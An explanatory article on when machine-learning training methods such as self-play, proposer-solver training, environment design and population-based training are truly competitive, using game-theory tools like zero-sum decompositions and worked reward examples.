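# What counts as competition in self-play, proposer-solver training, environment design and population-based training

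## What are these training methods, and why does it matter which are competitive?

Self-play, proposer-solver training, environment design and population-based training are machine learning methods in which several learners take part, or one learner takes several roles. Most of them belong to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. People often call all four competitive, but whether a method is competitive depends on who receives which reward, and its name does not reliably show that. The word seems natural for a model that plays chess against itself, since chess is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. It is less clear that the word fits a program that writes exercises for another program, or a set of models that train side by side without interacting.

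### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner has a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Here the policy is usually a neural network that outputs probabilities for actions, such as 40% for one move in a chess position and 5% for another. After each action, the environment gives the learner a number called the reward. The rewards in an episode (one game, one walk through a maze, one attempt at a maths problem) add up to the return, and training aims to maximise the average return. Nobody tells the learner which action was right, whereas in supervised learning it copies labelled examples.

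A common way to train such a network is the policy gradient. The learner tries some actions, records the return that followed each one, and adjusts the network's weights so that actions with good returns become more probable. "Good" here means better than a baseline, usually the average return from the same situation. The difference between the return and that average is the advantage, and the update for each action is

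advantage × (the change in the weights that makes the action more probable).

Suppose one move brings a return of 10 and another brings 12. Without a baseline, both returns are positive, so each update makes whichever move the learner tried more likely, and the better move becomes favoured only over many trials. Subtracting a baseline, here the average of 11, gives advantages of −1 and +1, so the first move immediately becomes less likely and the second more likely. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a teaching page on policy optimization, proves that this subtraction does not bias the result. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so a constant added to every return cancels out on average. The baseline reduces noise, which makes learning faster and more stable. With it, a return equal to the average leaves the policy unchanged.

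### Verifiable rewards, and why problems run out

For a language model, the action is typically a whole written answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. In the arithmetic set-up described in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the verifier checks only the final answer, so two quite different solutions can earn the same reward. For code, the verifier runs the model's program against tests. Because no person has to read the answers, developers can score very large numbers of them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) credits the method with substantial gains in mathematics and code, but adds that many tasks, including creative writing, have no such verifier.

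The baseline in this setting often comes from the model's other attempts at the same problem. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model answers each problem several times, and the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four attempts succeed, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one succeeds, it gets about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58, so the rare success counts for more. If all four succeed or all four fail, the rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

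How often this happens depends on the solve rate, p, the share of attempts that succeed. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With 16 attempts and a solve rate of one half, a mixed group is almost certain. At a solve rate of 95% the chance is about 56%, and at 99% it is about 15%. The formula is symmetrical, so a problem the model solves once in a hundred tries is as unlikely to produce a mixed group as one it fails once in a hundred. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, that the strength of the expected update scales with √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a solve rate of one half and 0.1 at 99%.

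A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) reports that all-wrong groups are common early in training, when the model is weak, and all-correct groups become more common later. In *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), another 443 problems had become too easy to teach the model anything by step 80 of a single run. One remedy is to discard such problems. *DAPO* (2025) keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch with solve rates strictly between 0 and 1. This method reached the same performance sooner, but it cannot add new problems to the set.

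Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this loss. They had a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters make 128 attempts at each of the roughly 7,500 training questions in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. It answered 2,455 questions correctly every time and failed at most seven times on another 2,147. Further training on the whole collection raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.9%. Training on 2,147 new questions, which the model solved about half the time, raised it to 44.0%.

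Difficulty seems to have mattered more than novelty, at least for this one small model. The new questions came from a harder collection, so either could explain the gain, but the average also rose to 44.5% in another arm of the experiment that used no new questions. There, the researchers went back to the 2,147 nearly mastered questions, took one of the model's rare wrong answers to each, and made the model continue from partway through it. They chose the starting point so that the model recovered about half the time.

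A curriculum is a selection of tasks that changes to keep pace with the learner. People can assemble one by hand, but each improvement in the model makes more of their tasks too easy. This is why researchers are interested in training methods that generate suitable tasks automatically.

### The four families

**One model plays both sides of a board game.** *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presents AlphaZero, which uses one neural network to guide the moves of both players. A finished game scores +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The network learns from these games to predict the results and to prefer the moves that a look-ahead search favoured, which is a different update from the policy gradient. The updated network plays both sides of the next games, so the opponent improves as fast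 as the learner. Starting from random moves and the rules of chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish.

**A model that writes code puzzles and then solves them.** *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model as both proposer and solver, using no problems supplied by people. As proposer, the model might write a short program that sorts a list and keeps every second item, starting with the first, together with the list 5, 2, 9, 1. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output, 1 and 5. As solver, the model sees the program and the list and has to predict the output. Other puzzles hide the input or the program instead. The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver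 succeeds, and it earns nothing for a valid puzzle that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong, because neither teaches the solver anything.

Environment design varies the world in which the learner trains. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained an agent to find its way to a goal in mazes whose walls were placed by a second network, the adversary. A third network, the antagonist, attempted the same mazes. The adversary's reward increased with the margin by which the antagonist outscored the learner. It got no reward for a maze that was impossible or that both agents solved equally well, because their scores were then the same. The researchers call this method PAIRED and report that its mazes grow more complex as the learner improves.

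*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced **population-based training**. Many copies of a model train in parallel, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how large a step each update takes. The method periodically compares the copies' scores. It replaces a lagging copy's weights and settings with those of a better performer, then alters the settings slightly before training resumes. Unlike the maze-builder or the puzzle-writer, the method tunes settings during training and doesn't change the tasks. Jaderberg and colleagues used it on video games and on English-to-German translation, where the models have no opponent.

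### Names that mislead

The word "self-play" covers very different arrangements. *GameSmith* (2026), which trains language models on automatically generated games, uses it for two-player zero-sum games and calls self-play on games "the classic route to strong play". *CompassPlay* (2026), from the month before, describes the "classic self-play setting" as a proposer that writes tasks for a solver.

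In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and complain that the terms "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" lump together methods with quite different ambitions. Yet their own definition of self-play includes any training where the model generates its "own tasks or opponents". This fairly reflects how researchers use the term, but it groups competitive games such as chess with exercises the model sets itself.

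Zhao and colleagues compare Absolute Zero to AlphaZero because both learn from their own interactions without human supervision. This similarity concerns where the training data come from, and does not settle whether the proposer gains when the solver fails. Whether writing tasks counts as self-play at all is also disputed.

The names of the roles are no more reliable. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), which presents its method as a competitive game, a role called the Challenger writes queries to minimize the Solver's reward. Another system, R-Zero, also has a Challenger, but Chen and colleagues describe it as learning to pose problems at the edge of what its Solver can do. A query that the Solver cannot answer is ideal under the first aim, taken alone, but too hard under the second.

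The word "adversary" has the same problem, even within a single paper. Dennis and colleagues use it for an older kind of maze-builder, which is trained only to lower the learner's score and tends to wall off the goal completely. They also use it for the builder in PAIRED, which makes mazes that are hard but solvable and suited to the learner's current level, a role most people would call teaching. In population-based training, the step in which a weak model copies a strong one is called "exploit". The term comes from search theory, where it means making use of what already works, and the strong model loses nothing by being copied.

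### What depends on the classification

Developers are automating more and more of training. Yang and colleagues trace the shift from problems that people write and grade to rewards and curricula that the training process generates for itself. One reason for the shift is the worry that the strongest models will have little left to learn from human-written problems. AlphaZero surpassed human play in chess without learning from human games, by playing against an opponent. The opponent may have been necessary, because a rival with opposite interests searches out weaknesses, perhaps better than anything else does. Or any steady supply of tasks at the right difficulty might have been enough, and the opponent was just a convenient source of them. The evidence can't settle this until the methods are sorted by whether they are competitive. For example, Absolute Zero's success counts in favour of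 rivalry if its proposer is a competitor, but if the proposer is closer to a tutor, that success suggests that models can get beyond human data without any rivalry.

The classification also matters in practice. A developer might decide, as a precaution, not to train models in competitive settings with several agents, in case habits learned in contests appear elsewhere. The developer would then have to decide which methods to exclude. Even in chess self-play, which seems clearly competitive, does one network playing both colours count as several agents? Would the ban cover any model that writes its own exercises, or only one rewarded when the solver fails? Would it cover an adversary that sets well-judged mazes, just because it is called an adversary? And if overwriting the weakest models counts as competition, would the ban cover tuning an ordinary translation system?

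## How can one tell whether two learners are competing?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. It need not be a contest. For example, two oncoming drivers who must each pick a side of the road are playing a game, and both want to avoid a collision. When the players are learning systems, the payoffs are the rewards the developers programmed, so anyone who has the reward formulas can work out where the players' interests conflict.

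### Pure conflict, common interest and mixed motives

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin. The matcher wins if both coins show the same side; otherwise the mismatcher wins. Each cell of the table gives the matcher's payoff first.

| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Matcher: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. If a win were worth 1 and a loss 0, the payoffs would always add up to 1, and the game would be constant-sum. The players would have no reason to play differently, since each would still want exactly what the other wanted to avoid.

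A best reply is a choice that gives a player the highest average payoff, given the others' choices. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best reply, so nobody can gain by changing alone. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one side of the coin, because the loser could always win by switching sides. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal chances, which gives each an average payoff of zero. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random.

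A common-interest game is the opposite extreme. Suppose that two players each choose A or B, and earn something only if they choose alike:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Both players choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. Each tossing a coin to decide is also an equilibrium. They then choose differently half the time and earn only 5 on average, although neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Players can therefore score poorly without any conflict of interest, so a learner's low score is not evidence that something is competing with it.

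Most situations lie between these extremes. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give the example of two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and Vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally.

| | Vendor 2: airport | Vendor 2: beach |
|---|---|---|
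| Vendor 1: airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1: beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both go there and earn a combined $400. Their interests conflict over who has the beach, because Vendor 2 gains $20 by joining Vendor 1 there but reduces Vendor 1's earnings by $300. Yet both would rather share the beach than share the airport. This is a mixed-motive game, in which interests coincide over some outcomes and conflict over others.

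The economist Thomas Schelling argued that almost all decisions involving several people mix shared and conflicting interests, according to the background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that pure conflict makes up only a small share of a standard classification of simple two-player games. Yet many of the best-known successes of multi-agent AI come from games of pure conflict, including backgammon, chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, which may have made pure conflict look more typical than it is. For an unfamiliar pair of learners, mixed motives are the safer first guess, and the next step is to find out which outcomes the two rank differently.

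Payoffs can also be completely opposed without adding up to a constant. If the matcher played for $10 a round and the mismatcher for $1, their payoffs would sum to $9 in some cells and −$9 in others, but each would still gain only when the other lost. Game theorists call such games strictly competitive. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, by Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, defines them as games in which any change in the two players' behaviour that raises one player's average payoff lowers the other's. The paper proves that multiplying one player's payoffs by a suitable positive number and adding a constant makes any such game zero-sum, which textbooks had stated without proof. The forum post *Zero sum is a misnomer* describes this geometrically. If each outcome is plotted with the two payoffs as its coordinates, the points lie on a straight line that slopes downwards.

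The definition uses average returns because comparing single outcomes can miss an interest the players share. Suppose a game has three possible outcomes, which give the two players returns of (10, 0), (6, 9) and (0, 10). Moving from any one outcome to another helps one player and hurts the other. But both players would prefer (6, 9) to a coin toss between the other two outcomes, which gives each of them 5 on average, so their interests are not completely opposed. Reinforcement learners train on average returns, so this stricter definition is the right one for them.

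### Splitting payoffs into a shared and an opposed part

In a mixed game it would help to know how much of the payoffs is conflict. Kalai and Kalai show that any two-player game is the sum of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game, in exactly one way. If the payoffs in a cell are (a, b), then

(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, −(a − b)/2).

Payoffs of (3, 1), for example, are 2 for each player plus +1 for one and −1 for the other. For the vendors the split looks like this:

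| Vendor 1, Vendor 2 | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

The shared part is largest when Vendor 1 has the beach to itself. Vendor 2 still has a reason to go there, because the move cuts its deficit in the opposed (zero-sum) part from $260 to $100. Kalai and Kalai use the split to calculate a settlement. They add the best shared payoff, $340 each, to what the players would get from the opposed part under best play, which is $100 for Vendor 1 and −$100 for Vendor 2. Vendor 1 therefore gets $440 and Vendor 2 gets $240. To reach these amounts, Vendor 1 takes the beach, earns $600 and pays Vendor 2 $160 to stay at the airport.

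The settlement works only if the players can make binding agreements and pay each other, and if their payoffs are in a common unit such as money. The rewards of two learners usually have no common unit. If the matcher's payoffs in matching pennies are multiplied by ten, a win for the matcher gives payoffs of (10, −1), which split into a shared part of 4.5 and an opposed part of 5.5. The formula then gives a large common interest, even though the game is still one of pure conflict. Yet if GRPO trains the matcher, the tenfold increase doesn't change its updates, because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards.

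The split can also show opposition where there is none. Suppose two models work on separate maths problems and never interact. If one succeeds and the other fails, the payoffs (1, 0) split into a shared part of ½ and an opposed part of ±½. The split measures how unequal the payoffs are in each outcome. Telling whether there is a conflict also requires knowing what each player can influence.

### Games that are zero-sum in effect

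Suppose that each player in matching pennies also receives a bonus of 3 whenever the other player shows heads:

| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher: heads | 4, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Matcher: tails | 2, 1 | 1, −1 |

This game is strategically equivalent to ordinary matching pennies, and so zero-sum in effect, even though the payoffs sum to between 0 and 6 and both players do better when both coins show heads than when both show tails. Neither player can influence its own bonus. Against heads, for instance, the matcher gets 4 for heads and 2 for tails, the same difference of 2 as in the ordinary game. The best replies are therefore the same, and the only equilibrium is still for both players to choose at random.

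Likewise, a baseline does no harm in policy gradient learning because it does not depend on the learner's own action. This condition can fail in a game with several moves, where the other player may respond to what the learner did earlier. The learner then partly controls the bonus.

Equivalent games give players the same incentives, but not necessarily the same payoffs. In the game with bonuses, each player averages 1.5 under random play, while they would get 4 and 2 if both played heads. They therefore have a reason to make an agreement, which players of ordinary matching pennies never have, but two learners that each follow their own reward will not reach one.

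The literature uses more than one standard for when two games are equivalent. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, require every payoff difference between two of a player's own options to stay the same. *Best Response Equivalence* also considers a looser standard, under which only the best replies have to match. Doubling all of one player's payoffs, for example, changes the differences but not the best replies. Tewolde and Conitzer (2024), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, show that if a rule transforms payoffs one player and one strategy at a time, and has to preserve the best replies in every game, it can only multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number and add something to them.

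Best replies alone cannot settle whether two players are rivals. Suppose that each of two players can give up $1, and that the other then receives $3:

| | Give | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Give | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Keep | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Two players each choose whether to keep a dollar or give it up, and if one gives it up, the other receives more than $1. Keeping the dollar is always better by $1, so both keep it, although both would be better off if both gave. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game. If the other player receives only $1, giving moves a dollar from one player to the other, and the game is zero-sum. If giving up the dollar instead costs the other player $1 as well, both players always have the same payoff, and the game is one of common interest. Keeping beats giving by $1 in all three versions, so a learner has the same incentives in each.

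Hwang and Rey-Bellet found the same ambiguity in a standard model of an industry where three or more firms choose how much to produce. The model is strategically equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. An analyst therefore needs to know what each player has reason to do and how those actions affect the other player's payoff.

### What other decompositions measure

Several other ways of dividing up a game resemble measures of conflict but measure something else. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) first removes the part of each player's payoff that the player cannot influence, then divides the rest into a potential part and a harmonic part. In a potential game, one can assign a number to every combination of actions so that whenever a single player switches actions, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the number does. The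 players then act as if they were all trying to raise the same score. A potential game with finitely many actions always has an equilibrium in which no player chooses at random.

In the harmonic part, incentives form a cycle. In matching pennies, for example, if both coins show heads, the mismatcher wants to switch to tails, then the matcher wants to follow, then the mismatcher wants to switch back, and so on. Harmonic games almost never have an equilibrium in fixed choices. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) reduces the division to a single measure, which is zero exactly when a game is harmonic.

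The harmonic share of a two-player game does not measure how much the players conflict, even though Candogan and colleagues relate the harmonic part to half the difference between the two payoffs and the potential part to their average. The game of one-dollar gifts is zero-sum, but it is a potential game with no harmonic part. Both players keep their money, so its incentives never form a cycle. Rock-paper-scissors with different stakes for different wins is also zero-sum, and Candogan and colleagues find a potential part in it.

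When the players are neural networks, each adjusts a large set of continuous weights, so there is no table of actions. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) handles this case, as did *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018). Each player has a loss, a number it tries to make small, and repeatedly moves its weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The researchers use a matrix J to record how these directions change as any of the weights change. They split J into a symmetric part, ½(J + Jᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, ½(J − Jᵀ), where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. If the antisymmetric part is zero, the game is a potential game and training behaves like minimising a single function. If the symmetric part is zero, they call the game Hamiltonian, after a branch of mechanics in which systems conserve energy.

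In a simple example, one player controls x and tries to minimise xy, while the other controls y and tries to minimise −xy. Their losses sum to zero, and the equilibrium is at x = 0, y = 0. Starting from x = 1, y = 0, the second player increases y, then the first reduces x, and the pair circles the equilibrium without getting closer to it. With very small steps, x² + y² stays constant. A developer can use this analysis to judge whether training is likely to settle, but not whether the learners are competing, because a zero-sum game can settle and a game with shared interests can fail to.

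Letcher and colleagues warn that "zero-sum" means little when there are many players, because any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a player who does nothing and whose payoff is the negative of everyone else's total. For a population of learners, checking who gains at whose expense is more informative than adding up the rewards.

### A local test for setting and solving tasks

Researchers describe the relationship between proposer and solver in very different ways. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* presents it as a contest, while *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) calls its solver's objective "(partially) zero-sum" with respect to the proposer's. *Search Self-play* (2025) has the two roles both compete and cooperate. *INFUSER* (2026) describes a non-cooperative game that the reward design makes cooperative. In the technical sense used here, a game is non-cooperative whenever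 each player pursues its own objective without binding agreements, even if those objectives match.

A more direct check is to look at the reward rule. A solver that is rewarded for each correct answer always earns more when its solve rate p is higher, so the test is how the reward of the proposer, or setter, changes with p. Their interests are opposed where the setter's reward falls as p rises, and they coincide where it rises with p. Where it is flat, the setter neither gains nor loses when the solver improves.

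Suppose the solver's average reward is its solve rate, p. If the setter earns 1 − p, the two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum and the setter loses whatever the solver gains. If the setter also earns p, both gain whenever the solver improves. If the setter earns p(1 − p), its reward is highest at a solve rate of one half and has a slope of 1 − 2p. The slope is +0.6 at a solve rate of 20%, where both roles gain if the solver improves, and −0.6 at 80%, where the solver's gain is the setter's loss. The same reward therefore makes the roles cooperative below a solve rate of one half and competitive above it.

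Whether a setter and a solver are competing depends on how the setter's average reward changes with the solver's true solve rate, which can differ from the reward formula as written. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one role plants bugs in software and the other repairs them. The bug-planter's reward falls as the solve rate rises, except that it incurs a penalty if no repair succeeds. Its average reward is highest at a true solve rate of around 20%, although the formula alone favors bugs that are almost impossible to fix. The difference arises because training estimates the solve rate from only eight attempts. If a bug's true solve rate is 2%, all eight attempts fail about 85% of the time, and the bug-planter is penalized. Below the 20% point, the bug-planter gains when the repairer gets better.

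The test is also local in that it compares rewards on a given task, before the setter has had time to respond. An example in the same paper has a setter that poses long multiplications to a solver. As the solver improves, the setter can lengthen the numbers until the solve rate returns to the level that gives the setter the most reward. The solver's progress then doesn't reduce the setter's reward over the whole run, even if it would have done so on each fixed problem. A setter's reward may also depend on something besides the solve rate, such as the variety of its tasks, and a curve of reward against p leaves that out.

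### Conflict, difficulty and hostility

Difficulty and rivalry can each occur without the other. In the local test, difficulty is the level of p, while rivalry depends on the slope of the setter's reward. An examiner who earns the same fee however many candidates pass is not their rival, even if the exam is so hard that nearly everyone fails, because the examiner gains nothing from the failures. The exam itself has no payoff at all. A tutor whose pay rises with a struggling pupil's marks is not a rival either, even if the pupil gets only one question in twenty right. Rivalry can also exist without difficulty, as when a chess master plays a beginner and nearly always wins.

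Hostility is different again. Payoffs belong to the rules of a game, whereas hostility is a player's readiness to harm others even when there is nothing to gain. Two friends can play chess, a zero-sum game, without wishing each other ill, and a spiteful player can ruin a coordination game at its own expense. Schelling also separated the situation from the people in it, using "mixed-motive" to describe the relation between the players rather than a player's uncertainty about what it wants. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) quotes his description of that relation as "the mixture of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership and competition".

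The reward formula shows what training reinforced in a network in that setting, but finding out whether the trained network has acquired a general tendency to work against others requires an experiment in other settings.

### Four working questions

The following questions apply these distinctions to training methods. They are a working list drawn from game theory and from how training works, not an established standard. The answers for one method can differ from question to question, so they do not combine into a single score.

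1. Can what one party does change the other's payoff? To find out, hold one party's behaviour fixed and vary the other's. Two models that solve separate problems on separate machines fail this test, however unequal their scores. Without an effect in at least one direction, neither can help or hurt the other through its actions.

2. Does one gain by the other's loss, and over what range? If this holds for every possible change in behaviour, the game is strictly competitive. If it holds only for some, the useful answer names them, such as "at solve rates above one half". For task-setting schemes the local test gives the range, provided that the setter's reward depends only on the solve rate.

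3. Are they separate learners? Game theory assigns payoffs to players, but training changes weights, and a proposer and a solver may share them, as *CompassPlay* notes. One role's win and the other's loss then both go into updating the same network, and it is less clear that anyone has lost. What has to be established is which weights each reward updates.

4. Does one's success cost another its place? Imagine runners in separate heats, with only the eight fastest overall going through to the final. No runner can slow down a runner in another heat, but every fast time may push somebody out. Something similar happens in training when a program discards or overwrites the models with the lowest scores. A runner knows about the cut and may train harder because of it. A translation model whose reward depends only on the quality of its translations gets no such signal, so it can lose its place to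 another model without ever having had an incentive to beat it.

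## Is a model that plays against itself competing?

When one network plays both sides of a chess game, the two sides' payoffs are completely opposed, but both results train the same network. Every game it wins is also a game it loses, so it isn't obvious what training could improve or what the network is competing against.

### Who the opponent is

Playing against "itself" has meant several things. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the computer scientist Arthur Samuel described a program that judged positions by a weighted sum of features, such as each side's mobility. He first had it learn while playing both sides, with little success, and then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights, so Alpha's next opponent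 was the version of itself that had just won. After Alpha lost a set number of games, usually three, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights to redirect its learning.

In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) used a single backgammon network to choose the moves for both sides. The network picked the move it rated best for the side whose turn it was. It began with random weights, and some early games took thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. A later version, which also had some hand-designed features and a short look-ahead, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

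AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. According to Silver and colleagues, the best version so far played both sides of every training game. The network being trained learned from those games without playing in them, and it replaced the best version only if it won more than 55% of the games in a test match between the two. AlphaZero dropped the test match and played every training game with the latest weights. It still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, so the test match was probably not essential in Go, although the two programs also differed in other ways.

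*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this line of work from Samuel to AlphaGo Zero and attributes the speed of self-play to its curriculum, in which the games get harder as the player improves.

### Why there is nothing to maximise jointly

If one policy plays both seats of a zero-sum game, its return averaged over the seats is always zero, however well it plays, so this average gives it nothing to learn from. *GameSmith* therefore defines a separate objective for each seat. The update treats one seat as the learner and the other as a fixed part of the environment, repeats this with the seats swapped, and adds the two results.

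A small change to the shared weights alters how both seats play, and each seat's play affects both returns. If the change in the first seat's play raises that seat's return by a, it lowers the second seat's by a. Likewise, the change in the second seat's play raises that seat's return by b and lowers the first seat's by b.

| | First seat's return | Second seat's return |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the first seat's play | +a | −a |
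| Change in the second seat's play | −b | +b |

The four effects add up to zero. Holding the opponent fixed keeps only each seat's effect on its own return, which leaves a + b. The update ignores −a and −b, the harm each seat's better play does to the other. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, where both seats have the same options and payoffs, a equals b, so the two seats push the weights in the same direction.

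Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, apply this to language models that play simple text games, with a prompt that tells the model which role it has. Their update is the average over games of

Σ over seat 0's turns (R₀ − b₀) ∇log π(move) + Σ over seat 1's turns (R₁ − b₁) ∇log π(move), with R₁ = −R₀.

R₀ and R₁ are the two seats' final results, b₀ and b₁ are their baselines, and ∇log π(move) is the change in the weights that makes the move more probable. This is the policy gradient described earlier, applied once for each seat.

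Each seat needs its own baseline because many games favour the player who moves first. If the first player wins 70 out of 100 games and loses 30, its average result is +0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. With a single baseline of zero, a win from either seat would count as +1. With separate baselines, a win counts as +0.6 from the first seat and +1.4 from the second, so the more surprising win has the larger effect.

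Liu and colleagues keep a running average for each game and role. Without it, their models began leaving their reasoning sections empty after about 200 training steps. *GameSmith* has hundreds of game variants and may visit each only a few times, so a running average for each would be unreliable. It instead combines the current batch's results with a prediction based on results across the whole collection.

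### One update by hand

Suppose a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Like most networks, it gives each move a score and makes the move's probability proportional to e raised to that score. To make a move more probable, the policy gradient raises its score by 1 minus its probability and lowers every other move's score by that other move's probability, with each change multiplied by the advantage and a step size.

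The policy now plays one game against a copy of itself. Seat 0 chooses paper and beats seat 1, which chooses rock. The game is symmetric, so both baselines are zero, and the advantages are +1 for seat 0 and −1 for seat 1.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Change in scores from seat 0 (paper, +1) | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Change in scores from seat 1 (rock, −1) | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
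| Total change in scores | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Probability after a step of size 0.1 | 46.0% | 33.7% | 20.3% |

When a policy plays rock-paper-scissors against itself and paper beats rock, the update makes that policy more likely to play paper and less likely to play rock. If the update instead credited each move with the sum of the two results, +1 and −1, the policy would not change, because the sum is zero.

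The new policy earns an average of about 0.014 per round against the old one, but still exactly zero against its own copy. Developers therefore cannot tell from a self-play score whether a policy is improving, and have to test it against older versions or other programs.

### When beating the last version is progress

A model can learn to beat its previous version without becoming better overall. Suppose each new version in rock-paper-scissors is the best reply to the one before. If the first version always plays rock, the second will always play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, but after three rounds of training the policy is back where it started.

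A better target is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) takes this as the goal of self-play. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is also the minimax solution, so each player gets the best result it can guarantee against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move at random a third of the time. This strategy averages zero against every opponent, so nobody can exploit it, but it also gains nothing against an opponent who always plays rock.

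Whether self-play reaches an equilibrium depends on the game and the procedure. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that convergence is provable for zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess and Go. In these games a player can see the whole position and never needs to choose at random. Games with hidden information, such as poker, often require random play, and self-play in them can oscillate and produce a policy that is easy to exploit. Even for chess, the proofs apply to idealised learners with enough capacity and computation, so they don't show that a particular trained network has reached an equilibrium.

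*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) distinguishes self-play methods in which the latest strategy should converge from those in which the average of all strategies so far should. In fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, each player makes the best reply to the opponent's average behaviour so far. In rock-paper-scissors, the latest choice keeps changing, but the average approaches a third for each move. The average strategies in fictitious play converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The average is therefore the policy to use after training, because the latest strategy may still be to play only rock.

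A neural network has no simple record of its average behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes using reinforcement learning to find a good reply to the other players' average strategy, and supervised learning to train a policy that imitates the average of the player's own past replies. A simpler approximation is to choose the opponent at random from all earlier versions. Under this rule, as *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, version 11 plays each of its ten predecessors in a tenth of its games. A version that always plays paper would then do badly if earlier versions often played scissors. Some developers train whole leagues of opponents.

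*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play can succeed in one game and fail in another. The paper proves that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the result between two agents is the difference in their ratings. In the cyclic part, each agent's losses to some opponents balance its wins against others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

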